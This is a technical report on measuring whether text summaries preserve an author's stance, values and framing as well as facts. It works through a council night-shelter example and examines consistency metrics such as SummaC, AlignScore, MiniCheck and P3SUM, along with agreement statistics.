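# Measuring Whether Summaries Preserve Stance and Values as Well as Facts

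## What a summary can change without stating anything false

Many people who read a summary never open the source text, so anything the summary changes tends to go uncorrected. Researchers who compare summarisation systems have mostly cared whether a summary includes the important content and whether it is true to the source. The rating guidelines in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describe important content as the points that a knowledgeable reader of the source would think essential. *SummEval* (2020), a benchmark of human ratings, has separate scales for these two qualities, which it calls relevance and consistency, and two more for the prose, fluency and coherence.

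A summary is factually consistent if the source supports every statement in it. The usual test is entailment: one text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "The bridge closed on Monday and Tuesday" entails "the bridge closed on Monday" but not "the bridge closed for repairs". This definition of consistency has hardly changed in years. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) and *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) use the same sentence in their scoring instructions: a consistent summary "contains only statements that are entailed by the source document". *Averaging Bias* (2026) more bluntly instructs its model judge (a language model that scores texts in place of a human rater) that paraphrase is acceptable and "only factual content matters".

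None of this concerns what the source argues for. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) raised that problem in *P3SUM*. They argued that a faithful summary should keep the author's perspective as well as the facts, and found that existing systems shifted the political leaning of news articles more than half the time.

### The night shelter

Suppose someone writes this about a council's budget plan:

> Closing the night shelter would save £200,000 a year. It would also put forty people on the street in January. That is indefensible, and the council should reject the plan.

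Here are five summaries of it.

- A: Closing the night shelter would save £2 million a year.
- B: Closing the night shelter would save £200,000 a year.
- C: The plan to close the night shelter would save money and affect forty people.
- D: The author wants the council to reject the plan because forty people would lose shelter.
- E: The plan to close the night shelter may have drawbacks.

Only A contains a false statement. Its figure is ten times too high, and a competent consistency check should catch the error. With the figure corrected, A becomes B. B should get a full score for consistency, but a councillor reading it in a hurry would probably take it as a point in favour of closing the shelter.

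The source entails B, C, D and E for two reasons. A text that entails two statements also entails each one alone, so a summariser can drop either and the source will still entail the summary. A text that entails a claim also entails every weaker version of it, so "would put forty people on the street" entails "may have drawbacks". Describing what the summaries lost requires other terms.

### Stance, leaning, values and framing

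Stance is a position for, against or neutral toward a named target. In the shelter passage, the target is the closure plan and the stance is against it. Stance differs from sentiment, which is the overall positive or negative tone of a text. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, gives the example of someone calling a policy "harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supportive in stance. The choice of target also matters, and *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) points out that the text need not mention the target. For example, someone could ask for the shelter author's stance on spending cuts in general, which the passage only hints at.

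Political leaning is a left, centre or right label for a whole text. It has no single target, so it is easier to apply than stance but much coarser. A classifier might well label the shelter passage left, though a conservative parish priest could have written it. A summary that praised the shelter but omitted the council's decision might lose the stance without changing the label. Liu and colleagues, who measured leaning, acknowledge that their three categories are coarse and that their classifier reflects American political news.

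A value is a general standard of what is good or right, such as fairness, security or loyalty. Schwartz (2022) distinguishes values from attitudes, which concern a particular action or object, while values apply across situations. People also rank their values, and the ranking guides them when two values conflict. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) illustrates such a conflict with the question of whether having privacy matters more than having a safe country. The shelter author ranks the welfare of forty people above saving public money, without naming either value. Someone else might oppose the closure because people sleeping rough would make the town centre less safe. That person would take the same stance because of a different value, so a summary that swapped one reason for the other would pass any test of stance.

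Framing is selection, emphasis and wording that favour one interpretation of the same facts. The standard account, Entman's *Framing* (1993), lists four things a frame can do: define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. The shelter passage does all four in three sentences. The problem is forty people on the street, the cause is the closure, the judgment is "indefensible" and the remedy is a vote against the plan.

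Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to show how much framing can matter when the facts stay the same. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. 72 percent chose the first programme over a gamble with the same expected result when it was described as saving 200 people, but 22 percent chose it when the description was that 400 would die.

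*Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) reframed 60 news articles in three ways without altering a fact: through evaluative words, through grammar that makes one actor more or less prominent, and through the order of information. In the shelter case, "the council would turn forty people out" uses grammar to make the council prominent, while "forty people would lose their beds" leaves it out. Three language models then tried to rewrite the reframed articles with as little framing as possible. They scored about 0.84 out of 1 for keeping the facts but undid between 4 and 7 percent of the framing edits. The task was rewriting rather than summarising, but the result is good evidence that a score for keeping the facts is a poor measure of framing.

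A summary can also change whether a stance is endorsed or reported. A writer endorses a stance by asserting it directly and reports it by attributing it to someone. The shelter author endorses the view that the closure is indefensible. Summary D turns this into a report ("the author wants"), which is accurate and usually what a reader needs. Turning a report into an endorsement does more damage. If a news story says "campaigners called the closure indefensible" and the summary reads "the closure is indefensible", the summary presents the campaigners' opinion as the reporter's.

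*Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) illustrates the difference with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers". The writer is committed to the company having said so, but only the company is committed to the phasing out. Murzaku and Rambow tested language models on sentences in which human annotators had marked who believes what. The best F1 scores (explained below) were 78.9 out of 100 for the writer's own beliefs and 25.3 for beliefs the writer attributes to others. The system that scored best on attributed beliefs most commonly erred by misidentifying the believer, often naming the writer instead. Those models are well behind today's, but the confusion persists. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents an automatic judge that penalised AI agents for errors they were only reporting.

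### Four kinds of change

Reversal leaves the reader with the opposite of the source's stance. Its crude form ("the author supports the closure") is false. A summary can also reverse the stance using only true statements, as in "Although it would put forty people on the street in January, closing the night shelter would save £200,000 a year." This sentence keeps both facts but now leans toward closing. Summary B also leans toward closing, because of what it leaves out.

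B is also the clearest example of the second kind, omission of one side. D omits something too, though less obviously. It keeps the author's conclusion but drops the £200,000, so its reader never learns that the author knew about the saving and decided it wasn't worth it. Liu and colleagues noticed this pattern in their data. The summaries scored high on factuality, and their content did appear in the articles, but they covered only certain sides of the argument. This fits Entman's account, in which what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes.

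Weakening and strengthening change how firmly the source appears to hold its position. E weakens it by turning a definite and serious harm into a possible drawback and omitting the call to reject the plan. An entailment test accepts weakening, for the reason given above, but at least in principle rules out strengthening. "Closing the shelter would be a crime" does not follow from "that is indefensible", although a lenient judge might accept it as paraphrase.

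*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models preserve a position on a five-point scale, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". A model wrote an argument for a given position, and a second call to the same model read the position back from the argument. Across 112 debate topics, none of nine models recovered the original position more than 70 percent of the time with default settings. The three main patterns were reversal to the other side and two kinds of strengthening, in which moderate positions came back as extreme ones and neutral positions came back as opinions. With GPT-5.4, "agree strongly" was recovered in 99.6 percent of cases and plain "agree" in 14.7 percent. These rates do not carry over to summarising, where the model starts from a text that a person has already written, but they suggest that a check with only "for" and "against" as labels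 would miss many changes in stance.

The fourth kind of change is the replacement of moral language. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) describes an article that quotes several NGOs strongly condemning an American climate plan. "The NGOs criticized the US plan" would be an accurate summary but would lose the condemnation. Summary C does this to the shelter passage, where being put on the street in January becomes being "affected", a word that would also cover a change in opening hours. Summary D drops "indefensible" but keeps the stance and the reason for it, so it would pass a check for stance but fail one for moral language. Whether C's wording is a fault is debatable, because some rubrics, such as the one in *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), reward neutral wording.

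A summary can make several of these changes at once. C replaces the moral language and omits the author's conclusion, and E makes the harm sound less severe and omits the saving.

### Kappa, F1 and correlation

To measure any of these changes, someone has to label texts, and the labels are worth little if two careful people would label the same text differently. The simplest check is the share of cases on which two raters agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

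kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give an example in which two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart rate recordings into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85 percent. One obstetrician calls 30 percent of the recordings abnormal and the other 45 percent, so random labeling in those proportions would produce agreement on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52 of them. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses these bands, describes them as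 arbitrary.

F1 measures success at finding one particular label. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that get flagged), so it stays low if either is low. If we treat the first obstetrician's labels as the truth, six recordings are abnormal. The second obstetrician flagged those six and three others, so precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.80.

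Kappa and F1 are useful when a label is rare. If five of 100 summaries reverse the source's stance, a detector that never reports a reversal is correct 95 percent of the time, but its kappa and its F1 for reversals are both 0.

When an automatic metric outputs a score instead of a label, researchers evaluate it by correlation. They have people rate a set of summaries, run the metric on the same set and check whether its scores rise and fall with the human ratings. *HaRiM+* (2022), which proposes one such metric, distinguishes three coefficients. Pearson's measures how close the relation is to a straight line, Spearman's how consistently one score rises with the other, and Kendall's how well the metric reproduces people's ranking of the summaries.

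The level of comparison matters at least as much as the choice of correlation coefficient. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) distinguishes system-level correlation, which compares the average scores of summarisation systems, from summary-level correlation, which compares different summaries of the same source and then averages over sources. A metric can rank systems well because its errors cancel out over many texts, yet still be a poor guide to any one summary. System-level correlation also has fewer data points. *SummEval* has 1,600 pairs of article and summary but covers only 16 systems, so a system-level correlation on it has only 16 data points.

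A metric's correlation with human ratings also depends on the question the raters answered. Under the definition of consistency quoted earlier, people scoring the shelter summaries should give B the top mark, and a metric that matched them perfectly would do the same.

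## What factual consistency metrics check and what they let through

The many automated consistency checks differ in how they divide the source and summary into pieces and in how they decide whether a piece of the source supports a piece of the summary.

### Sentence entailment

The most direct approach uses a natural language inference model, which takes two short texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Early attempts gave such a model a whole article and a whole summary, and the results were little better than guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, attributed this to the length of the texts, since the models had been trained on pairs of single sentences. In one of their examples, the model gave a 0.91 probability that an article entailed its three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported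 the last sentence.

Their method, also called SummaC, splits both texts into sentences and runs the model on every pair. For each summary sentence it keeps the score of the source sentence that supports it best, and then it averages:

score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

E(i, j) is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, and N is the number of sentences in the summary. In the example, the best scores for the three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary gets their average, 0.67.

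A second version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the scores for a summary sentence. On six datasets of human judgments it reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4 percent, against 72.1 percent for the simple version. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing gets 50 percent.)

The formula is easy to apply to the shelter summaries. Each has one sentence, so N is 1 and the score is just the best available probability. Suppose the entailment model is perfect, outputs only 0 or 1, and knows what "it" and "the plan" refer to. The result still depends on how finely the method cuts up the source:

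| Summary | Single sentences | Blocks of two sentences | Whole passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: would save £2 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: would save £200,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: would save money and affect forty people | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D: author wants the plan rejected because forty people would lose shelter | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E: may have drawbacks | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A fails everywhere because nothing supports its figure. C draws on the first and second sentences of the passage and D on the second and third, so no single sentence entails either. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with summary sentences that combine several source sentences. A real model would give C and D scores between 0 and 1. Even so, the standard single-sentence setting rates the only summary that reports the author's conclusion the same as the false one.

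Because the metric averages sentence scores, deleting the author's conclusion can also raise a summary's score. If we join B and D into a two-sentence summary, it scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 in the single-sentence setting. Deleting D, which contains the conclusion, raises the score to 1. Laban and colleagues give an example with the same arithmetic, where removing the unsupported third sentence raises the score from 0.67 to 0.985, but in their case the deletion improves the summary.

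### Questions and answers

Another family of metrics turns the summary into a quiz about the source. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, compared the possible components of such a metric and combined the best ones. Their metric works in four steps:

1. Software picks out noun phrases in the summary, which will serve as answers.
2. A model writes a question for each answer, using the summary as context.
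3. Another model answers the question from the source.
4. A scoring model rates how closely the two answers match.

The final score is the average over all questions, and a question with no answer in the source counts as 0. In the paper's toy example, the Knicks beat the Rockets in the source but beat the Bucks in the summary. For the question "Who did the Knicks beat?", the source's answer, "the Rockets", gets a match score of only 0.20 against "the Bucks".

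Summary A would fail in the same way, because the answer in the source to "How much would closing the night shelter save a year?" is £200,000. B would pass. The method works well for errors about who, what and how much, but verbs and adjectives often express stance. Suppose the source says "the council should reject the plan" and a summary says the council should approve it. The metric might pick "the council" as an answer and generate the question "Who should approve the plan?" A model that overlooks the verb in the source could also answer "the council", and the metric would count the two answers as a perfect match.

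### Trained checkers, atomic claims and model judges

AlignScore, released in 2023, replaces the general inference model with one trained specifically to judge whether a text supports a claim. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes its training data and scoring method. The model was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks, including paraphrase, question answering and fact verification. The metric cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or parts of words), scores each summary sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score and averages those scores. SummaC uses the same formula with smaller pieces of source. The whole shelter passage fits in one chunk, so the last column of the table applies.

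The same paper shows how brittle the scores can be. AlignScore gave 0.98 to a correct sentence about mountains with elevations of "2,000 ft" and 0.02 to the same sentence without the comma. But it gave 0.97 to a sentence that misspelled the name of Napoleon's wife, Marie Louise, as "Mari Louze".

*MiniCheck* (2024) presents a much smaller checker that labels each sentence supported or unsupported. For its training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which every fact took two sentences to establish, then versions with one of those sentences missing. Only the full document supports the same claim, so the model has to learn to check every part of it. The checker matched GPT-4 on a benchmark of ten datasets at one four-hundredth of the cost.

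The developers merged "contradicted by the source" and "not mentioned in the source" into a single label because contradictions were rare in their benchmark. This makes the label less useful for checking stance, since a summary that reverses the author's position gets the same label as one that adds a harmless detail.

FActScore, also from 2023, splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and reports the share that the evidence supports. This is thorough but requires many comparisons. According to *MiniCheck*, a biography of 110 to 150 words yields 26 to 41 atomic facts, and checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons.

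Splitting a summary sentence into atomic facts can expose a misreported stance. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary sentence says that airlines blame delays on weather and labour problems, "but experts disagree". In the source interview, the expert disagreed about labour but accepted the excuse about weather. One of the sentence's four atomic facts is that experts disagree about weather, which the interview does not support.

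Splitting a sentence into separate facts can also remove the evidence of slant. The slanted sentence from the first section, which began "Although it would put forty people on the street", splits into two true facts, neither of which includes the word "although".

A model judge is the most flexible option. It scores summaries against a written rubric, often from 1 to 5. The rubric could cover stance, but the consistency rubrics quoted earlier cover only entailment. Judges also have weaknesses that matter whatever the rubric covers.

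### Why summary B passes

All the methods described so far take a sentence, claim or noun phrase from the summary and check whether the source supports it. If the summary omits part of the source, that part has no effect on the score.

If the last sentence of the shelter passage were "That is a price worth paying, and the council should approve the plan," the author would be taking the opposite side. B, C and E would still follow from the passage and A would still be false, so their scores in the table would not change. Only D's score would drop, from 1 to 0 in the whole-passage column. A score that stays the same when the source switches sides cannot show whether the summary kept the source's position. D's score can show this, but only because D states a position.

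A practical option is to write questions from the source and try to answer them from the summary. *QuestEval* (2021) does this in addition to the usual check and combines the two results into one score for consistency and relevance. Running the entailment test backwards would not help, since a summary is shorter than its source and almost never entails it.

Fabbri and colleagues decided against generating questions from the source because this could confuse consistency with relevance. Polytope, one of the datasets in the SummaC benchmark, had counted omissions as inconsistencies, so they relabelled those summaries as consistent. With the original labels, *QuestEval* had scored 70.3 percent on Polytope, against 62.0 and 62.7 for the two versions of the SummaC metric. This may well be because *QuestEval* generates questions from the source.

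Pure consistency metrics deliberately exclude omissions. This is defensible, because a user could not tell from a single score that combined errors and omissions whether a summary contains something false or lacks something important. But anyone who uses a pure consistency score to decide whether a summary is fair to the source's author will miss any unfairness caused by omissions.

### Reversed and opposing arguments

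*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) tested whether existing metrics detect when a summary states the wrong position. Each source was a set of passages, averaging about five, from opinion articles on one topic by one side of American politics. Five graduate students highlighted the excerpts that contained the main arguments in 50 of these sources, and a language model rewrote each excerpt as a one-sentence key point.

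The researchers then built summaries by mixing genuine key points with false ones. Some of the false points were reversals of genuine ones, and others came from the opposing political side. In one case the source argued that Ron DeSantis's plan for an election police force threatened democracy, and the corrupted summary praised the plan for strengthening democracy. This produced 370 pairs of source and summary, each with two known scores:

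coverage = genuine key points in the summary / all key points in the source

faithfulness = genuine key points in the summary / all key points in the summary

For example, if a source has five key points and a summary contains three of them plus one reversal, coverage is 0.60 and faithfulness is 0.75.

Ri and colleagues compared each metric with the known scores using Spearman correlation and a win rate, which is how often the metric gave the higher score to the better of two summaries of the same source. Guessing would produce a win rate of 50 percent. The table shows results for four consistency metrics, including UniEval, a trained model that scores several qualities of a text, and for Mistral 7B, a small language model that acted as judge with two different prompts.

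| Metric | Faithfulness: correlation | Faithfulness: win rate | Coverage: correlation | Coverage: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.650 | 77.3% | 0.261 | 50.3% |
| UniEval | 0.629 | 76.8% | 0.267 | 54.5% |
| MiniCheck | 0.578 | 74.7% | 0.099 | 43.5% |
| SummaC | -0.016 | 31.5% | 0.028 | 49.1% |
| Judge, faithfulness prompt | 0.706 | 53.7% | 0.462 | 39.8% |
| Judge, coverage prompt | 0.393 | 43.1% | 0.707 | 73.9% |

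AlignScore, UniEval and MiniCheck were fairly good at detecting reversed and opposing arguments. SummaC was useless, probably for the same reason it fails C and D in the shelter example. The sample summaries in the paper pack several key points into one long sentence, and no single source sentence could support all of them.

The judge's results are harder to interpret. Its scores had the highest correlation with true faithfulness, yet it picked the better of two summaries only 53.7 percent of the time, which is within the margin of error of chance. (An appendix reports slightly lower figures for the same model, 0.646 and 49.8 percent.) Scoring in whole numbers from 1 to 5 produces many ties, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The rubric is also inconsistent, since it defines faithfulness as the absence of factual errors but reserves the top mark for summaries that include all the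 main arguments. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did no better, with a correlation of 0.735 and a win rate of 34.3 percent. Today's judges are far stronger than either model, so these results are weak evidence about them.

In the coverage columns, which compare summaries of the same source that differ in how many of its arguments they keep, AlignScore scored the fuller summary higher 50.3 percent of the time and MiniCheck 43.5 percent. So the better consistency metrics do catch explicit reversals, and their failures mainly involve omissions and changes in emphasis or wording.

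Omissions are also more common than additions, at least in very short summaries. Ri and colleagues had politics students compare one-sentence summaries by Llama 3.1 8B with their sources. The average summary included 1.3 of the source's key points, left out 3.1 and contained 0.8 that were not in the source. A one-sentence limit makes omissions inevitable, and people do not fully agree on what the key points are. Pairs of annotators overlapped on 67 percent of the excerpts they marked in the sources, compared with 24 percent for random highlighting. When the researchers trained the model to prefer summaries that a judge had scored highly for both coverage and faithfulness, its summaries included an average of 1.7 key points, left out 2.5 and added 0.6.

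### Harmless edits and long documents

A metric is poorly suited to detecting important changes in a summary if its score also shifts with irrelevant changes in wording. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six metrics on 711 summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways meant to preserve its factual accuracy, such as paraphrasing, simplifying or replacing words with synonyms. An ideal metric would give the original and the edited version the same score.

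On the court judgments, paraphrasing alone cut AlignScore's average from 0.52 to 0.38, and making the summaries more concise cut it to 0.42. MiniCheck's average was much steadier, at 0.84 for the original summaries and between 0.83 and 0.85 after paraphrasing, shortening and synonym replacement.

MiniCheck and UniEval scores both fell sharply after one edit, in which GPT-4o rewrote statements using "logically equivalent" negations. On the court judgments, MiniCheck's average fell from 0.84 to 0.40 and UniEval's from 0.82 to 0.39. At least some of the drop looks deserved, although Mujahid and colleagues count it as a weakness. In their own example, a statement that certain neural networks "learn from observations of fluid dynamics" became a statement that they do not. Their automatic check also found contradictions in 54 to 68 percent of the sentences in the negated summaries, compared with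 at most about 5 percent for the other edits. If many of these negations did reverse the meaning, the result agrees with Ri and colleagues' finding that some metrics detect explicit reversals.

Another edit copied a sentence from the source that was unrelated to the summary's main ideas. On the court judgments, this raised the average AlignScore from 0.52 to 0.58 and the average SummaC-Conv score from 0.33 to 0.42. Both metrics average support across sentences, and a copied sentence has perfect support. MiniCheck's average fell from 0.84 to 0.78. A summariser could therefore improve its AlignScore or SummaC-Conv score by adding trivia, which would shift the emphasis away from the author's argument.

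Scores vary a great deal with the type of text. AlignScore gave expert-written summaries of the science fiction stories an average of only 0.18. The study has no human ratings of factuality, so it cannot establish which metric is most accurate, but a cutoff chosen on court judgments would be useless for fiction.

### Distortions that contradict nothing

*What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026) examines whether rewriting news changes who appears responsible for an event. Three language models each rewrote news articles as summaries and as stories told by an assigned narrator, such as a victim or a neutral observer. The two models that had not written a given text then checked it for six kinds of distortion and judged whether the narrator's point of view justified the change.

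One article reported that a man had persuaded his ex-partner to come to his home "and then allegedly raped her". In the story version, the two of them talk and the conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault", so the man is no longer the one who acts. The researchers counted 562 of 1,445 stories that contained nothing contradicting the article, and 34.0 percent of those still had a detected distortion of responsibility. The two judges agreed on such a distortion in only 27 of the 562, about 5 percent, so the true rate is very uncertain. About two-thirds of the distortions that concerned the perpetrator and had a clear direction reduced the perpetrator's responsibility.

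This finding applies mostly to stories. Both judges found a distortion of responsibility in 6.4 percent of the stories but only 0.4 percent of the summaries. The fact check was also more lenient than an entailment test, because it looked for contradictions rather than missing support. The article does not mention a conversation escalating, so a strict entailment metric should reject the sentence claiming that one did. It would also reject every detail the storyteller invented on purpose.

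Two other distortions matter more for summaries. One is omitting more substantive content than the length requires. The other, which Park and colleagues call claim laundering, is restating an attributed claim ("police said") as fact, which turns a reported position into an endorsed one. Both were common, and more so in summaries than in stories. However, the judges disagreed on more than a third of cases in this group, so the exact rates are not very reliable.

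An unsupported sentence also lowers a consistency score by the same amount whether it favours the left, the right or neither. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) examined which way such sentences lean. Four language models answered questions about 21,727 American political news articles, using only the article as evidence. An automatic detector marked between 7.8 and 21.3 percent of each model's sentences as unsupported, and a classifier then labelled those sentences left or right. It labelled 67.5 percent of them left-leaning, and 63.2 percent even when the article came from a right-leaning source.

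If that held for summaries, two systems with identical consistency scores could mislead readers in different political directions. But the evidence does not yet show this. The models were answering questions, not summarising, and all four are small or old by current standards. The classifier had an F1 of 0.74 and had to label every sentence either left or right. It was trained on whole articles, so it may be biased towards the left label on single sentences, and the comparison with an even split assumes it is not.

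### Consistency metrics in 2026

The metrics described above are still in use, though researchers have become warier of relying on any one of them. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, call individual metrics unreliable and combine two, SummaC-Conv and a measure of similarity between sentences. They generated pairs of similar summaries, kept only the pairs on which both metrics preferred the same summary, and trained models to favour that summary. Factual consistency improved in both old and new models, as measured partly with AlignScore.

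Requiring the two metrics to agree removes errors that only one of them makes, but it helps less with errors that both can make. Neither metric specifically tests whether a summary preserves the author's conclusion. This matters more as metrics become training targets, because training on them does little to make a model preserve anything they don't measure.

*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) again uses questions from both the summary and the source, but scores consistency and coverage separately. For consistency, a language model writes questions from the summary and compares the summary's answers with the source's. For coverage, it writes 6 to 12 questions from the source, ranks them by importance and counts how many the summary can answer. The method also lists the unanswered questions so users can see what is missing. On long-document benchmarks, its Kendall correlation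 with human ratings reached 0.683 for consistency and 0.738 for coverage.

This method, unlike the earlier ones, could lower summary B's score, because the question "What should the council do about the plan?" can be answered from the shelter passage but not from B. But that question may not be generated, since the prompt asks for questions about "key information" and does not mention the author's position. Even if it is, a summary that answered the other five of six questions would still get 0.83 for coverage.

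## Comparing stance labels on the source and on the summary

Pure consistency metrics do not detect when a summary omits the author's conclusion. Labeling the stance of the source and the summary, then comparing the labels, tests more directly whether the summary preserves the author's position. This comparison can detect a missing conclusion because the omission may change the summary's label.

### Success rate and stance distance

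Liu and colleagues defined two measures of this kind in *P3SUM*. Their labels were left (-1), centre (0) and right (1). The labels against, neutral and for can be numbered the same way.

success rate = pairs with equal labels / all pairs

stance distance = average of |source label − summary label|

The shelter passage is against the closure plan, so the source's label is -1. If a labeller marks summary B as for the plan (1), C and E as neutral (0) and D as against it (-1), the distances from the source for B, C, D and E are 2, 1, 0 and 1. Only D matches the source, so the success rate is 25 percent. The stance distance, which is the mean of the four distances, is 1.

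Subtracting the share of changed pairs from the stance distance gives the share of summaries that crossed from one side to the other. This works because a changed pair adds 2 to the total distance if it crosses sides and 1 if it doesn't. In the example, the share is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, since only summary B crossed.

By the same arithmetic, a stance distance in the main results of *P3SUM* must be wrong. The paper reports a success rate of 54.4 percent and a stance distance of 0.28 for its new system on political news. That success rate means 45.6 percent of the pairs changed, so the distance must be at least 0.456 under the definition. Another table gives 0.56 for the same result, and the system's distances on two other datasets show the same twofold discrepancy, with the larger figures fitting the definition.

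### The P3SUM results

Liu and colleagues had six systems summarise 500 news articles and used an automatic classifier to label the leaning of every article and summary. Two of the systems were OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 generation, and the other four were smaller models trained to summarise. The summary's label differed from the article's in 55 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the system.

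The human-written reference summaries in two standard datasets, which researchers use as models of good summarising, did no better. The label changed in 57.0 percent of cases in CNN/DailyMail and 60.8 percent in XSum. An automatic factuality metric gave the systems it scored between 0.84 and 0.94 out of 1. The systems date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they are the best-known evidence that a factual summary can misrepresent the source author's politics.

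The paper also introduced a system of the same name, P3SUM, designed to keep the summary's leaning the same as the article's. It uses a diffusion language model, which starts with random noise and refines it into a summary over 1,000 steps. Every step has a rough draft of the whole summary, so a classifier can estimate the draft's leaning. The system then calculates which changes would make the article's label more probable and adjusts the draft in that direction.

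This produced success rates of 54.4 percent on political news, 55.3 percent on CNN/DailyMail and 54.8 percent on XSum. The best competing system on each dataset reached 53.5, 48.7 and 53.2 percent. Telling a large language model to respect the article's political bias had mixed effects. For example, Falcon's success rate rose from 40.8 to 46.6 percent on CNN/DailyMail but fell from 41.5 to 39.6 percent on political news.

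Without the steering, P3SUM's success rate on political news was only 33.7 percent. The stance distances imply that steering also cut the share of summaries that crossed sides from about 27 to 10 percent. However, the same classifier both steered and scored the summaries. If it associates certain words with the left, a system can raise its score by using those words, whether or not a reader would find the summary left-leaning. The gain therefore shows that steering changed the classifier's scores, but not that it preserved the author's perspective.

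Some of the classifier's labels are hard to defend. One system summarised a centre article about the 2020 election as "Biden must confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change", and the classifier labelled this right. Another system's summary of a centre article contained only the Associated Press copyright notice. The classifier did not label that centre either, so it must have labelled it left or right.

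Liu and colleagues asked people to check 150 of P3SUM's summaries of political news. The raters judged that 59 percent preserved the article's stance and 49 percent were faithful to its facts. The researchers took the closeness of that 59 percent to the classifier's 54 percent as support for the classifier. But two averages can be close even if people and the classifier disagree about which summaries preserved the stance. At those rates, two unrelated sets of judgments would agree on about 51 percent of summaries. The raters also saw only P3SUM's output, so their judgments cannot show whether steering helped.

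### Apparent changes caused by classifier errors

Suppose that every summary in a collection keeps its source's leaning. A perfect classifier would give a success rate of 100 percent, but a real one will falsely indicate a change whenever it mislabels one text of a pair and labels the other correctly. The calculation below, which is new to this report, estimates how often this would happen.

Let a be the probability that the classifier labels a source correctly, and b the probability that it labels a summary correctly. Assume that its errors on the two texts are independent and that each of the two wrong labels is equally likely. The labels can match in two ways:

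- Both are correct, which has probability ab.
- Both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and they happen to be the same wrong label, which is true half the time.

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/2

The rest of the pairs appear to change although nothing has changed.

| Accuracy on sources (a) | Accuracy on summaries (b) | Pairs that appear to change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 18.5% |
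| 0.80 | 0.80 | 34% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 48% |
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 57% |
| any | 0.33 (guessing) | 67% |

A classifier that is right 80 percent of the time produces apparent stance changes in a third of the pairs. If its accuracy on summaries is only 60 percent, it produces them in nearly half.

The same assumptions allow a rough correction when some summaries really do change the leaning. Let P be the expected agreement for unchanged pairs. Pairs that did change will still get matching labels by accident (1 − P)/2 of the time. If the observed success rate is S, the true share of unchanged pairs is:

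(2S + P − 1) / (3P − 1)

The human summaries in CNN/DailyMail had a success rate of 43 percent. If the classifier were 80 percent accurate on both articles and summaries, the true share of article-summary pairs with the same stance would be 53 percent. That share would be 68 percent if accuracy were 80 percent on articles and 60 percent on summaries, and essentially 100 percent if accuracy were 75 percent on articles and 49 percent on summaries.

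The classifier's accuracy on full articles was probably near the lower of those figures. *POLITICS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the classifier, which was trained on news from 11 American outlets. By comparing articles about the same story, it learned to represent articles from outlets on the same side as similar and articles from opposing outlets as different. It scored an F1 (averaged over the labels) of 74.9 out of 100 on one collection of news articles and 70.3 on another. Its accuracy on summaries is unknown, so the *P3SUM* results are compatible with either widespread distortion or very little.

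### Correlated errors and short summaries

A classifier's errors on a source and its summary are unlikely to be independent. The summary borrows words from the source, so a phrase that causes an error on one text may cause the same error on the other. Shared errors make the labels match more often. If a classifier with 80 percent accuracy always made the same errors on both texts, comparing its labels would show no false changes in stance.

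A high success rate can be worthless, because a classifier that labels every text "centre" would give every summariser a perfect score and miss every real change in stance. Anyone who reports a success rate should also report how often the classifier used each label.

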